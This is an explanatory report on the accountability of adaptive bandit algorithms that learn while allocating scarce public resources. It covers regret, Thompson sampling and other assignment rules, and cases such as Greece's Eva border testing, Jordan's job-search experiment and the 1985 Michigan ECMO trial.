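# Accountability for adaptive algorithms that learn while allocating scarce public resources

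## What a learning allocation system is

A learning allocation system is an algorithm that assigns a scarce public resource and uses the observed results to change later assignments. The resource may be a medical test, a grant, a place on a training course or a day of an inspector's time. Public bodies have long rationed such resources by queue, lottery, formula or official judgment, and officials have learned from the results of earlier choices. A learning allocation system combines allocation and learning in one procedure, so each decision is also a small experiment. The rule applied to one person may therefore differ from the rule applied to a neighbor a month earlier.

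The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law in the United States, could use such a system because only a small share of the worksites it covers can be inspected each year. The agency and its state partners cover more than 8 million worksites, according to OSHA's *Commonly Used Statistics*. In fiscal year 2025, according to OSHA's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, federal inspectors carried out 30,283 inspections and state programs 38,335, or less than one for every hundred worksites. For fiscal 2026 the agency planned only 20,855 federal inspections.

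OSHA's *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* (2025) describes one of the agency's methods for choosing workplaces to inspect. The directive took effect on May 20, 2025, and lasts two years unless a new one replaces it. It covers workplaces outside construction with 20 or more employees and relies on injury figures that employers must file. OSHA draws up four lists: workplaces with high injury rates, workplaces whose high rates have kept rising, a random sample of workplaces with low reported rates, and a random sample of employers that filed nothing. Local offices then draw workplaces at random in groups of 5 to 50 and, with limited exceptions, must open an inspection at every one before starting on the next group.

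OSHA says it visits a sample of low-rate workplaces to check the reported data. These visits can also uncover danger at workplaces whose figures look safe. If OSHA dropped them, inspectors could make a few more visits to bad sites this year, but the agency would lose one way of finding out that the figures were misleading.

An earlier OSHA program chose some inspections at random, which allowed Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, to estimate that an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9 percent. They also estimate that OSHA could have averted up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where a machine-learning model predicted the largest reduction. Their article in The Regulatory Review, *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, estimates that this could have prevented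 injuries to up to 16,000 more workers over the decade they examined. These estimates were made in hindsight and do not come from a live system. OSHA has since asked Congress for $6.5 million for data work that includes machine-learning tools to predict high-risk workplaces.

### The bandit problem

The mathematics of learning while choosing began with medicine. Lattimore and Szepesvári, in *Bandit Algorithms*, trace it to a 1933 article by William R. Thompson, who objected to trials that went on allocating treatments blindly while evidence about them came in. The name dates from the 1950s, when researchers had people play a slot machine with two levers, each paying out at an unknown rate. (A "one-armed bandit" is an old name for a slot machine.)

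In an example from Lattimore and Szepesvári, a player has pulled each lever five times and has ten pulls left. The left lever has paid an average of $4 a pull and the right $2. Pulling only the left lever from now on would be exploitation, which means choosing the option that currently looks best. Trying the right lever again would be exploration, which means choosing an option to learn about it. The case for exploring is strong here because the difference between the levers comes entirely from a single $10 payout.

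A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among options, receives the result of only the option it chose, and shifts toward options that do well. A contextual bandit also uses characteristics of each person or case, such as a workplace's industry and injury history. The simplest version sorts cases into groups and runs a separate bandit in each. The reward is the measured outcome that the designers set the system to maximize. OSHA judged its targeting program effective partly because inspectors found more violations per visit than in its other planned inspections outside construction. Johnson and colleagues instead counted injuries averted. A system that maximized violations found could pass over a workplace where a visit would prevent more harm.

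Regret is the reward lost compared with always having made the best choice. For decisions taken one at a time, the cumulative regret over *n* decisions is

$$R_n = n\mu^{*} - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} X_t\right]$$

Here μ* is the average reward of the best option, X_t is the reward received at decision *t*, and 𝔼 denotes an average over chance. Regret is the total reward expected from always using the best option, minus the total reward expected from the system's own choices. If one type of inspection finds a serious hazard on 30 percent of visits and another on 20 percent, a system that uses the second type for 150 of its 1,000 visits has a regret of 150 × 0.10, or 15 hazards.

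With a good algorithm, regret per decision shrinks toward zero as decisions accumulate, but total regret can keep growing. Lattimore and Szepesvári report that, for yes-or-no rewards, every possible rule has a worst-case total regret that grows at least in proportion to the square root of *n*. Some people will get the worse option so that the system can discover that it is worse. An agency cannot calculate its regret from its own records, because that requires the results of choices it did not make.

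Agencies usually decide in batches, a batch being a group of decisions made together before anyone knows their results. Henderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Ads*, a survey of learning algorithms in law and public policy, define cumulative regret for this case as

$$\text{regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j \in S_t^{*}} r_{jt} - \sum_{i \in S_t} r_{it}\right]$$

S_t is the set of cases the system selects in period *t*, S*_t is the set that would have yielded the highest total reward, and r is the reward from each case. The formula subtracts the reward of the actual selection from that of the best possible selection in each period, then adds up the differences.

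A trial in Kenya shows how much a single batch of results can change the odds of assignment. Esposito and Sautmann (2022), in *Adaptive Experiments for Policy Choice*, tested six formats of automated phone call that encouraged parents to read with their children. NewGlobe, an organization that runs schools and supports public ones, implemented the trial. Results from the first of two waves determined each format's share of the second, and these shares ranged from zero to 39 percent. Parents started the exercises in 8.40 percent of calls under the best format and 3.93 percent under the worst.

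The trial's purpose was to pick one format for later use, so regret meant the loss from a wrong final choice, not the loss to families during the trial. In simulations, adapting the shares raised the probability of picking the best format from 86 to 93 percent. It also cut the expected loss from 0.05 to 0.02 percentage points of engagement, a very small reduction in absolute terms. A public body likewise has to decide before it starts whether it is learning for the people it serves now or for those who come later.

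### From advertising to public law

Technology companies adopted bandit algorithms to place advertisements, recommend news and set prices. In a 2021 survey, Henderson and colleagues at Stanford University warned machine-learning engineers against using those methods unchanged in government, a mistake they called the "advertisement fallacy."

They start by observing that many agencies already decide sequentially without a formal rule. An environmental regulator that picks facilities through a mix of random checks and investigators' intuition is both exploring and exploiting, but has never written down how much it does of each. A written rule would let oversight bodies see the trade-off and dispute it, provided the agency lets outsiders see the rule. Informal practice, according to the survey, tends to entrench the status quo and resist criticism. However, *Bridging the gap*, a 2024 review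 of machine learning in public decisions by Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, cautions that formalizing a bad practice can reinforce the inequalities already in it.

The comparison with advertising is imperfect partly because of the bandit model itself. Lattimore and Szepesvári assume throughout their book that today's decisions do not affect tomorrow's choices or rewards. An inspection that cuts injuries for five years breaks that assumption because it changes the workplace the system learned about. Reinforcement learning, a wider family of methods, covers such problems by taking each action's later effects into account.

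Public agencies also have more than one goal. An environmental regulator wants to catch the worst polluters and must also estimate how many facilities break the law overall, much as the US tax authority uses audits both to recover money and to measure underpayment. Henderson and colleagues sketch a combined objective, which is to minimize regret plus α times the error in the population estimate. That estimate covers everyone eligible, including those the system did not select. The value of α determines how much reward the agency will give up for a more accurate estimate. Choosing it is a policy decision, but an engineer who copies an advertising system sets it to zero by default.

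Results also come back late. An advertiser often sees a click within seconds, but Brazil's federal anti-corruption audits of local governments can take years, and the agency must choose the next year's audits before the current ones finish. Audits of small governments probably finish sooner, so the early evidence over-represents them. The results may also be unreliable. Two health inspectors can give the same restaurant very different scores, and a system that doesn't correct for this will send more inspectors to places where inspectors are strict.

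The reasons for a public body's decisions also matter. The survey describes a medical model that associated asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, but it existed because hospitals treated asthmatic patients faster. An advertiser could tolerate such a correlation, but a public body that withheld care because of it would be acting on a false reason.

The survey set a research agenda. Its formulas are proposals that have not been tested in working agencies, and it contains no promise that learning algorithms would solve the problems it lists.

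### Fixed, retrained and continuously updated systems

Public algorithms differ in how their rules change. An agency may train a model once on past records and apply the same scoring rule until someone replaces it. A fixed model like this becomes outdated. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts unemployment and loses accuracy as the labor market changes. But a reviewer can examine a fixed rule before launch and know that the same rule will decide cases afterwards.

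Other agencies retrain the model at intervals on newer records, so the rule stays fixed for a month or a year and then changes. A third kind of system updates its assignment rule as results arrive, as Greece's border testing for Covid-19 did. Frequent retraining and a batched bandit can look alike from outside, but a bandit makes some of its choices in order to learn, whereas an ordinary retrained model learns only from the records that earlier choices produced.

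OSHA's targeting program is a borderline case for these categories. Officials update its inspection lists by hand, most recently by replacing 2021 injury figures with those for 2023. Employers report these figures, so the agency's choice of whom to inspect has little direct influence on the data behind the next list. That choice would have a direct influence if the lists came from a model that learned from inspection findings.

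Retrained and continuously updated systems select their own training data, which Henderson and colleagues identify as the source of their distinctive danger. For example, one facility may pollute more often than another, but early results may happen to favor visits to the cleaner one. The system may then inspect the cleaner facility year after year and never return to the dirtier one, so it never collects the data that would correct the error. The survey also describes how firms could exploit this. A group of similar companies might fight every audit so hard that auditing them yields nothing, and the algorithm would then stop selecting any of them.

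A single review before launch misses all of this, because the rule under review will no longer be in use six months later. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a policy paper on reinforcement learning, argues that static thresholds cannot capture how such systems perform in the world. If review happens only after launch, people may suffer avoidable harm in the meantime. Henderson and colleagues suggest that learning systems could shorten this delay, since random exploration measures effects while the system runs. But these measurements protect people only if an official reads them and has the power to stop the system. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues point to periodic re-approval of deployed systems, and Henderson and colleagues call for continuous oversight in place of one-time procurement.

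### Benefits and burdens

An agency can use a learning allocation system to distribute scarce benefits, such as grants or treatments, or scarce burdens, such as audits or inspections. The people with a grievance are those the system passes over for a benefit or selects for a burden.

Exploring with a benefit may give a place to someone who ranks low on current evidence, at the expense of someone who ranks high, whereas exploring with a burden means auditing a person the agency has no particular reason to suspect. Mistakes are also easier to see with burdens. An audit that finds nothing produces a file, and the taxpayer knows about it. But when a job seeker who would have done well on a course never gets a place, there is no record of the error, and the job seeker may not know about it.

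Some resources are both a benefit and a burden. An inspection protects employees but burdens their employer, so an owner may resent a visit that a worker would have asked for. The system's goal needs to be defined as carefully as the resource. As Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues note, an employment office may favor people at high risk of long-term unemployment because it expects early help to work best for them, or because it thinks they deserve more help. These reasons call for different rewards, and a system built on one will disappoint anyone who assumed the other.

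### What accountability requires

Accountability for a learning allocation system requires someone who must answer for it, someone they answer to, a record that makes checking possible, and a consequence or remedy when a check finds a fault. The person who answers must be an official with authority to change the rule, since a vendor or data team can explain a model without power over the policy behind it. That official may answer to a legislature, a court, an auditor or the person affected.

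OSHA requires local offices to document every deletion and deferral from their inspection lists, and to keep the records for three years after the resulting cases become final. Only the agency and its state counterparts may see the lists, so an employer who suspects unfair selection depends on a court or an auditor to check them. For a learning system, a reviewer would need, in addition to the saved list, the version of the rule in force on the day of selection, the results the system had learned from, and the assignment probability, meaning the chance the system gave that workplace of being selected.

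*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a running document for this purpose, which a system's operators would update whenever they changed what it optimizes or the assumptions behind it. According to *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023), one part of the report requires designers to state which outside bodies the system will deal with and how it will remain accountable to them. The reports therefore cover answerability and record-keeping but provide no remedy, although *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* suggests that people at risk could use them in litigation.

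When a system learns from its results, remedying an error involves more than it would under a fixed rule. Suppose an inspector wrongly records a violation and the employer wins an appeal. The agency can cancel the penalty, but the false result is already in the system's data and may have raised the chance of inspection for every similar workplace. The agency must therefore correct the data and recompute the rule, as well as compensate the employer who appealed.

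## How the system chooses people and learns from the results

Suppose an employment office has places on two training programs, A and B, and does not know which gets more people into work. Someone first has to decide which result counts as success. Each week, a learning allocation system would then score the new applicants, set their odds of getting each program, fill the places, wait for results and update its estimates. Every stage contains a decision about who gets what, even though the process looks like engineering.

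### The decision cycle

Someone first has to choose the reward, which is the outcome the system tries to improve. The office could count people in paid work after six weeks or after a year, or it could count their earnings. A program that pushes people quickly into short-lived jobs might do well on the six-week count but badly on the other measures. Designers have a practical reason to prefer quick measures, since the system learns nothing until results arrive. Outcomes that nobody measures, such as whether the job suits the person, don't affect who gets a place. A reviewer should therefore ask who chose the reward, because it may not have been the people who built the system. *An Adaptive Targeted Field Experiment* (Caria, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) reports that in a job-search experiment in Jordan, the choice came mainly from the objectives of the organization running the program and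 of its donors.

The office then estimates how likely each applicant is to succeed in each program, usually by pooling results within groups of similar people. Narrow groups allow closer targeting but contain few results, so statisticians often use results from other groups to improve the estimates for small ones. Deciding which characteristics the office may use, and which people it will treat as alike, is a policy choice. An applicant from a group with poor past results gets a low score even if their own prospects are good.

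The odds depend on both the scores and how much the office decides to explore. Caria and colleagues suggest putting more weight on knowledge when many other people will later receive whatever the experiment recommends, and more weight on the participants' welfare when they are especially vulnerable.

If program A has room for only 30 people, or operates only in the capital, an applicant's real chance of getting a place depends on when and where they apply. If staff can override the computer, each override also changes the real odds. *Bandit Allocational Instability* (2026) reports that standard bandit rules can divide their choices very differently from one run to the next on the same problem. Two training providers of similar quality could therefore end up with very different numbers of trainees because of luck in a few early results.

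While the office waits for results, it has to keep assigning people using old information. Some people will stop answering the phone, and someone must decide whether to count them as failures or leave them out. The early weeks are the hardest to defend, because the system explores a lot and knows little. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) warns that exploration can lower results in this phase, and proposes using data from completed fixed experiments to estimate, before launch, whether a bandit algorithm would do better.

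Finally, the office updates its estimates and must decide how long to count old results. Keeping every result makes the estimates steadier, but last year's results may mislead if the labor market has changed. The data also come from the system's own earlier choices, which can bias even a simple average.

### Three assignment rules

An assignment rule sets the odds. Suppose 12 of the first 20 people in program A found work, as did 8 of the first 20 in program B.

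The simplest rule, epsilon-greedy, uses the option that looks best so far for most decisions and picks at random for a fixed share, written ε (epsilon). If there are two options, A is ahead, and ε is 10 percent, A gets 90 percent of people outright and half of the remaining 10 percent, or 95 percent in all. The rule is easy to explain and audit, but its odds don't depend on the strength of the evidence. They would be the same if A led by only 11 successes to 10.

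An upper-confidence-bound rule gives each option the benefit of the doubt. It adds a bonus for uncertainty to the observed success rate and picks the option with the highest total. In a common version the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{s}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}}$$

Here *s* is the number of successes in *n* uses of the option, *t* is the number of decisions so far, and ln is the natural logarithm. With 20 people in each program, the bonuses are equal, so the next person goes to A. If the office had tried B only five times, with two successes, A would score 0.60 + 0.57 = 1.17 and B would score 0.40 + 1.13 = 1.53, so the next person would go to B. The rule doesn't use a lottery, so anyone with the same data can reproduce the decision. However, two applicants with the same characteristics who arrive together will both get the same program, which leaves nobody to compare them with.

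Thompson sampling assigns people to each program with a probability equal to the current probability that the program is the best. The calculation starts from a prior, which describes what the office believes before it has data. Under a uniform prior, every success rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally plausible. If program A then has 12 successes and 8 failures, the plausible values of its success rate follow a bell-like curve, the Beta(13, 9) distribution, with an average of 59 percent. If program B has 8 successes and 12 failures, its curve is Beta(9, 13), with an average of 41 percent. The probability that A's true rate is higher than B's is about 0.9, so Thompson sampling sends about 90 percent of people to A. To assign each person, the computer draws one rate at random from each program's curve and chooses the program with the higher draw.

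These odds depend on the amount of evidence. With 120 successes out of 200 in A and 80 out of 200 in B, the observed rates would be the same as before, but B's share would fall almost to zero. Kasy and Sautmann (2021) explain in *Adaptive Treatment Assignment in Experiments for Policy Choice* that the rule soon all but stops learning about the options it has marked as inferior. That serves people now in the queue as long as the early evidence was right and conditions stay the same.

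An agency can guard against this by assigning a fixed share of people evenly. If the share is γ and there are *k* options, the chance of getting an option becomes

$$(1-\gamma)\,p + \frac{\gamma}{k}$$

where *p* is the Thompson probability. With a fifth of people assigned evenly, A's share is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 82 percent. B's share rises from 10 percent to 18, and can never fall below 10. That minimum is a probability floor. Its price falls on those whom the office sends to B while believing that A is better, and the choice of γ determines how many of them there will be.

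### Choosing one policy at the end

Some agencies run an experiment in order to pick a single policy for everyone afterwards. Kasy and Sautmann designed exploration sampling for this purpose, and used it to choose among six recruitment strategies for an agricultural advice service in India. The method starts from the Thompson probabilities and shifts people away from the leader toward its closest rivals:

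$$q_d = \frac{p_d(1-p_d)}{\sum_{j} p_j(1-p_j)}$$

Here *p_d* is the probability that option *d* is the best, and *q_d* is the share of people it receives. Suppose three programs have probabilities of 70, 25 and 5 percent. Thompson sampling would use those figures as the shares, while exploration sampling would assign about 47, 42 and 11 percent. With two programs, exploration sampling splits people evenly, however likely one is to be the better option.

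Exploration sampling rests on the reasoning that once A leads, more results from A do little to settle whether B might be better. Kasy and Sautmann prove that, over many rounds, the expected loss from a wrong final choice shrinks exponentially under exploration sampling but only polynomially under Thompson sampling, which is far slower. Under exploration sampling, half of the participants receive the best option over time, and no other division that gives half of them the best option makes the loss shrink faster.

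The method ignores how participants fare during the experiment. Kasy and Sautmann consider this justified when the participants are few compared with the population the final policy will serve. The method therefore suits a pilot, but a border agency or tax authority that runs its system indefinitely never makes a final choice, and everyone it deals with is a participant.

### Border testing in Greece, 2020

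Greece reopened to tourists in the summer of 2020 with far fewer Covid-19 tests than arrivals. From August 6 to November 1, a system called Eva selected which travelers to test at all 40 points of entry. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, describes the system in detail. In August and September, Eva processed about 42,000 arrival forms a day and tested about one arriving household in six.

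The designers met twice a week with a government committee of scientists and policymakers. They defined the goal as maximizing the number of asymptomatic infected travelers caught at the border. This goal counts every infection equally, whether the traveler is heading for a crowded resort or an empty village. It also leaves out the one or two days that selected travelers spent isolating while they waited for results, although only about 2 in 1,000 tested positive.

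Each household had to file one form at least 24 hours before arrival, giving its country and region of origin and the age and gender of the person who filled it in. After consulting lawyers, the team left out occupation as too invasive, though it might have helped prediction. Eva began with one group, or "type," for each country. Once a week, a statistical procedure searched recent results for regions, ages or genders with a higher infection rate than their country as a whole, and split them off as new types. It only ever split off regions. The designers suspect that age and gender were of little use because one person filled in the form for a whole household.

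Estimating infection rates was difficult because positive results were so rare. One positive in 20 tests suggests a rate of 5 percent, but it could easily be a fluke. Eva therefore combined each type's own results with those of similar countries:

$$\hat r_k = \frac{\alpha + P_k}{\alpha + \beta + T_k}$$

*T_k* is the number of tests on type *k* in the last 14 days of results, and *P_k* is the number of positives among them. Eva discarded older results because infection rates changed quickly. α and β came from all countries under the same Greek entry rules. If α were 1 and β were 499, the type with one positive in 20 tests would get an estimated rate of about 0.4 percent.

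The program gave each type an index that rose with its estimated rate and with the uncertainty around that rate, much like an upper confidence bound. It assigned one test to the type with the highest index and then repeated the comparison. Laboratories took up to two days to report, so without an adjustment the same type would have had the highest index thousands of times in a row. The designers therefore had the program update the index after each assignment as if the expected result had already come in. This left the estimated rate unchanged but reduced the uncertainty, so another type could then have the highest index. The program made the same adjustment for tests already at the laboratory.

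The health authorities set a separate test budget for each point of entry. When a type's turn came, Eva used a test from the port with the most left, to save tests at small ports for rarer types. A traveler's chance of selection therefore depended partly on where they entered. On one typical day, the type with the lowest estimated risk received many tests because its passengers landed at an airport with unusually large testing capacity. Within each type and port, Eva picked individuals at random.

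The designers tuned the system so that every type with enough arrivals received at least 500 tests every 14 days, roughly what they needed to tell an infection rate of 0.5 percent from one of 0.1 percent. For most of the season, about 40 percent of tests went to travelers whom a purely greedy rule would not have selected. The average estimated infection rate among those tested was about 20 percent lower than it would have been under a greedy rule on the same day. The designers accepted this because a greedy system would soon have had no recent data on most countries and could have missed a sudden outbreak.

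Bastani and colleagues report that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travelers as random testing would have found with the same number of tests. Nobody ran random testing alongside it, so the comparison is an estimate. For each type on each day, the researchers took the infections Eva found and multiplied them by a ratio:

$$\text{infections found} \times \frac{\text{chance of a test under random testing}}{\text{chance of a test under Eva}}$$

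Suppose Eva tested 40 percent of the travelers of some type and found eight infections. Random testing that reached 10 percent of them would have found about two. This method is a form of inverse-probability weighting, and it works because Eva chose travelers at random within each type. The researchers added up these figures and estimated that random testing would have caught 54.1 percent of the infections that Eva caught in August and September, or that Eva caught 1.85 times as many as random testing would have (1 / 0.541).

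The calculation has some weaknesses. Many people who filed a form never traveled, so the researchers had to estimate actual arrivals, and they dropped the most extreme ratios to keep the total stable. They also excluded the 0.6 percent of arrivals whom border agents tested at their own discretion, which removes a common source of error in such comparisons. The advantage depended on how scarce tests were. It fell to 1.36 in October, when Greece could test 31 percent of arrivals instead of 18 percent.

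Random testing, Greece's original plan, is easy for any targeted system to beat. A harder comparison is with testing travelers in proportion to their home country's published cases, deaths or share of positive tests. Eva caught 1.25 to 1.45 times as many infections as these methods at the height of the season, and 1.09 to 1.14 times as many in October. Published figures were almost useless for predicting which countries' travelers were high-risk, and case counts typically lagged nine days behind what Eva measured at the border. Much of Eva's benefit therefore came from having recent test results from the travelers themselves.

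Eva's estimates helped identify countries whose travelers should have to show a negative test before arrival, but the government made the final choice, partly because its members found it hard to state in advance how much lost tourism an avoided infection was worth. It imposed the requirement on ten countries, and the researchers estimate that this cut travel from an affected country by about 39 percent.

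### Job-search help in Jordan, 2019

Caria and colleagues tested three kinds of help for Syrian refugees and Jordanians looking for work. The International Rescue Committee (IRC), an aid organization, ran the program in Amman, Irbid and Mafraq, and enrolled 1,663 Syrians and 2,107 Jordanians during 2019. One group received a cash grant of 65 dinars, about $92. Another received information on job interviews and labor rights, and a third received a "nudge" consisting of a planning calendar, a video and text-message reminders. A control group received only a flyer and 4 dinars, which the other groups also received.

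The researchers sorted people into 16 groups by nationality, gender, schooling and work experience. For the first six weeks, everyone had a 25 percent chance of each of the four options. After that, the team used what it called the Tempered Thompson Algorithm, which is Thompson sampling with a fifth of people assigned evenly across the options, so everyone had at least a 5 percent chance of each one. The estimates for each group drew partly on results from the other groups, and more heavily when the groups responded alike.

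The algorithm's reward was whether a person had wage employment six weeks after enrolling, according to a short phone call. In the control group, 4.9 percent had jobs, and none of the three kinds of help made a significant difference. The algorithm favored the nudge at first but later reversed itself, and by the last week it was assigning people to the four options in similar proportions. It did find differences between the options in a few groups, and it ended up giving cash to almost 60 percent of new Syrian women with little schooling and no work experience. Across the whole sample, adaptive assignment raised employment by about 0.2 percentage points compared with an even lottery.

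Longer-term surveys gave very different results. Two months after enrollment, 9.1 percent of Syrians in the control group were employed, and the cash grant raised employment by 5.2 percentage points over that rate. At four months, the control group's rate was 5.2 percent, the grant's effect was 3.8 points, and recipients' earnings were about 65 percent higher. Information raised employment nearly as much as cash at two months, but its effect had faded by four. None of the options improved employment among Jordanians.

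The delay explains only part of the gap. A single interviewer the participants had never met made all the six-week calls, while IRC staff they already knew carried out the later surveys. The researchers think many people, particularly refugees, told a familiar person about informal work they would not mention to a stranger. If so, the algorithm was maximizing willingness to report a job as well as employment.

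The team simulated the experiment with the two-month results to see what a better reward might have achieved. Simulated employment was 11.2 percent with no help, 12.4 percent with an even lottery and 13.4 percent with the adaptive rule, so learning would nearly have doubled the experiment's benefit to its own participants. The simulation treats the estimated two-month effects as the true ones, so it shows what the rule could do with a responsive measure but does not prove that it would have done so in 2019.

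Even a two-month measure would have missed much of what the participants cared about. In group discussions, men and women said that formal factory jobs came with bad pay or bad treatment, and many women wanted to start a business at home. The reward did not count home businesses or grant money spent on medical bills. Before the results came in, the IRC's local staff predicted that cash would work best, although they greatly overestimated how well.

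The value of tailoring the help to each group is also uncertain. Caria and colleagues estimated that giving each group its best option would raise employment at six weeks by 1.7 points over no help, compared with 0.6 points for giving everyone the single best option, but the margins of error overlap. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis, 2026) reanalyzed the data without assuming there is only one best way to match people to options. Its estimates are generally more conservative but still show a benefit from tailoring among Syrians.

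### Public systems that learn, and some that do not yet

A system's learning may also bring no benefit. The French public employment service tried a contextual bandit on 16 versions of an email that encouraged job seekers to complete an online skills profile. The emails increased visits to the site, but *An Adaptive Experiment to Boost Online Skill Signaling and Visibility* (Hoffmann, Picard and colleagues, 2023) reports that the bandit did no better than sending the versions at random. A later attempt to match emails to individuals made no significant difference either.

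India's Kilkari program learned from live results in a trial in early 2025. The health ministry's program makes weekly recorded calls about pregnancy and infant care to millions of women. It had been choosing call times at random and making up to nine attempts to get an answer. Missed calls matter because the program automatically drops women who hear less than a quarter of the messages for six weeks running. More than half of the women enrolled in the state of Odisha in January 2022 left the program within six months, according to *Improving Health Information Access in the World's Largest Maternal Mobile Health Program* (2024).

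In *Learning to Call* (2025), Dasgupta, Maniyar and colleagues tested a bandit that chose among seven daily time slots for calls to women in two districts of Odisha. It pooled results across women with similar habits, since a few weeks of calls reveal little about any one person. For three weeks, all the women got calls at random times. For the next two weeks, the bandit chose the times for about 6,500 women, while about 6,400 continued to get calls at random times. Women answered 46.3 percent of the bandit's calls and 44.8 percent of the random ones. The bandit's group had already been half a point ahead during the random phase, so the true gain may be closer to one point. The figures cover only women who stayed in the program, and the bandit counted an answered call as a success whether or not the woman listened to the message or acted on it. The system allocated convenient call times,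 which is a much milder form of rationing than deciding who gets a medical test.

Kenya's judiciary is preparing a system that comes closer to allocating a scarce resource, because its courts send many civil disputes to mediation and skilled mediators are in short supply. The courts referred 40,636 cases between April 2016 and April 2026, and 17,011 ended in full agreement, according to the Judiciary of Kenya's *Court Annexed Mediation*. *SMaRT* (Farabi, Marti Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that would estimate how much each mediator raises the chance of agreement, update that estimate as cases close, and propose a mediator for each new case. A court officer would accept or reject the proposal.

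As of February 2026, this algorithm had learned only in simulation, although it had approval for a year-long randomized trial. Exploration matters to the mediators themselves because, in the simulations, a version that started from past records and relied only on its average estimates kept using experienced mediators and failed to find good newcomers. A version modeled on Thompson sampling gave newcomers more cases and reached agreement in up to 49.5 percent of cases, compared with 47.3 percent for a rule that always picked the mediator with the best current estimate and room for another case. Administrators would have to decide how strongly the system should avoid overloading the best mediators. The reward is any agreement, so a settlement that one party accepted under pressure would count as a success.

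The simulations assume that past results reveal real differences in skill, and an earlier field test casts some doubt on this. In that test, the judiciary and its partners randomly assigned cases to mediators with above-median or below-median records. The World Bank's *A Justice System's Leap from Records to Results* reports that the mediators with better records closed cases 15 percent faster but reached agreement at about the same rate as the others.

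## Whether it is fair to shift the odds as evidence comes in

Thompson sampling and similar rules assign more people to whichever option has done best so far. Medical researchers call this response-adaptive randomization, a clinical-trial design in which the chance of each treatment changes with the results of earlier patients. The design spares some people the worse treatment. But early patients are less likely than later ones to get the better treatment, and the trial may end without showing clearly which treatment that is. Doctors and statisticians have argued over this trade-off since 1985, when a hospital in Michigan reported a trial of this kind on 12 newborn babies.

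### The Michigan trial of 1985

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) takes blood out of the body, adds oxygen and pumps it back, so that damaged lungs can rest. In earlier work at three centers, 28 of 40 dying newborns who weighed more than 2 kilograms had survived with it. In *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (1985), Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues explain that the University of Michigan team wanted a randomized comparison but was reluctant to withhold a lifesaving treatment from half the babies. The trial enrolled only babies who, by the team's criteria, had at least an 80 percent chance of dying despite the best conventional treatment.

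The team used a rule called randomized play-the-winner, which works like drawing balls from an urn. The urn starts with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional treatment. To assign a baby, a statistician draws a ball at random, notes the treatment and puts the ball back. If the baby survives on ECMO or dies on conventional treatment, the statistician adds an ECMO ball. If the baby dies on ECMO or survives on conventional treatment, the statistician adds a conventional ball. The statistician stops drawing once ten balls of one kind have been added, and later babies get the treatment that did better.

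| Baby | ECMO balls | Conventional balls | Chance of ECMO | Treatment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | ECMO | Survived |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 67% | Conventional | Died |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 75% | ECMO | Survived |
| 4 to 9 | 4 to 9 | 1 | 80% to 90% | ECMO | All survived |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 91% | ECMO | Survived |

Ten ECMO balls had now gone in, so the next two babies received ECMO without a draw, and both survived. In total, all 11 babies on ECMO survived, and the one baby on conventional treatment died. Survival meant leaving the hospital. Three of the 11 died later, one after a brain hemorrhage during ECMO and two after complications of conditions they were born with.

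Bartlett and colleagues wrote that the study proved ECMO's superiority. Many readers disagreed because only one baby had received conventional treatment, and that baby was sicker than the others. If the babies had an 80 percent risk of death, 11 survivors in a row could hardly be luck. But the 80 percent figure came from past experience, for which the team published no detailed data. Another hospital reported at the same time that all 15 of its babies with a similar illness had survived on a modified form of conventional ventilation.

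The Michigan team pointed to babies outside the trial who had also met its criteria. With these included, all 19 babies who received ECMO survived and all five who did not receive it died. The additional babies had not been randomly assigned to a treatment, however, and doctors had left two of them out of the trial because of other serious conditions.

The rule itself made such a lopsided result likely. Suppose ECMO always saved the baby and conventional treatment never did. An urn that starts with one ball of each kind would then assign an average of two out of ten babies to conventional treatment, with a 36 percent chance of assigning one or none. Bartlett and colleagues thought afterwards that they should have started with two or three pairs of balls. Starting with three pairs would raise the average to three babies and lower the chance of one or none to 13 percent. The evidence would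 be better, but one more baby would die on average.

Statisticians also disagreed about how to measure the strength of the result. *Resist the Temptation of Response-Adaptive Randomization* (Proschan and Evans, 2020) cites two calculations, by the same statistician, of how often chance alone would favor ECMO at least this strongly if the two treatments were equally good. The probability is about 62 percent if the 11-to-1 split is taken as given, and about 5 percent if the split is treated as part of the result. The urn sent so many babies to ECMO because babies on ECMO kept surviving, so a standard test that takes the split as given throws away most of the evidence.

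### What the Harvard and British trials found

Doctors at two Harvard teaching hospitals in Boston decided that the Michigan data did not justify routine use of ECMO. In 1982 and 1983, 11 of the 13 babies they had treated conventionally for the severe form of the illness had died. They expected ECMO to do much better and wanted to limit deaths in a new trial. *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (Ware, 1989) describes their plan to randomize babies evenly until four had died on one treatment and then give every later baby the other.

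After 19 babies, four of the ten on conventional treatment had died and all nine on ECMO had survived. The next 20 babies all received ECMO, and 19 of them survived. Six of the ten babies on conventional treatment survived, although the hospitals' own records had suggested that one or two would. Past records were a poor guide to survival in Boston, and may have been in Michigan as well. Donald Berry, a statistician whose comment appeared alongside Ware's article, thought that the Michigan babies had been sicker.

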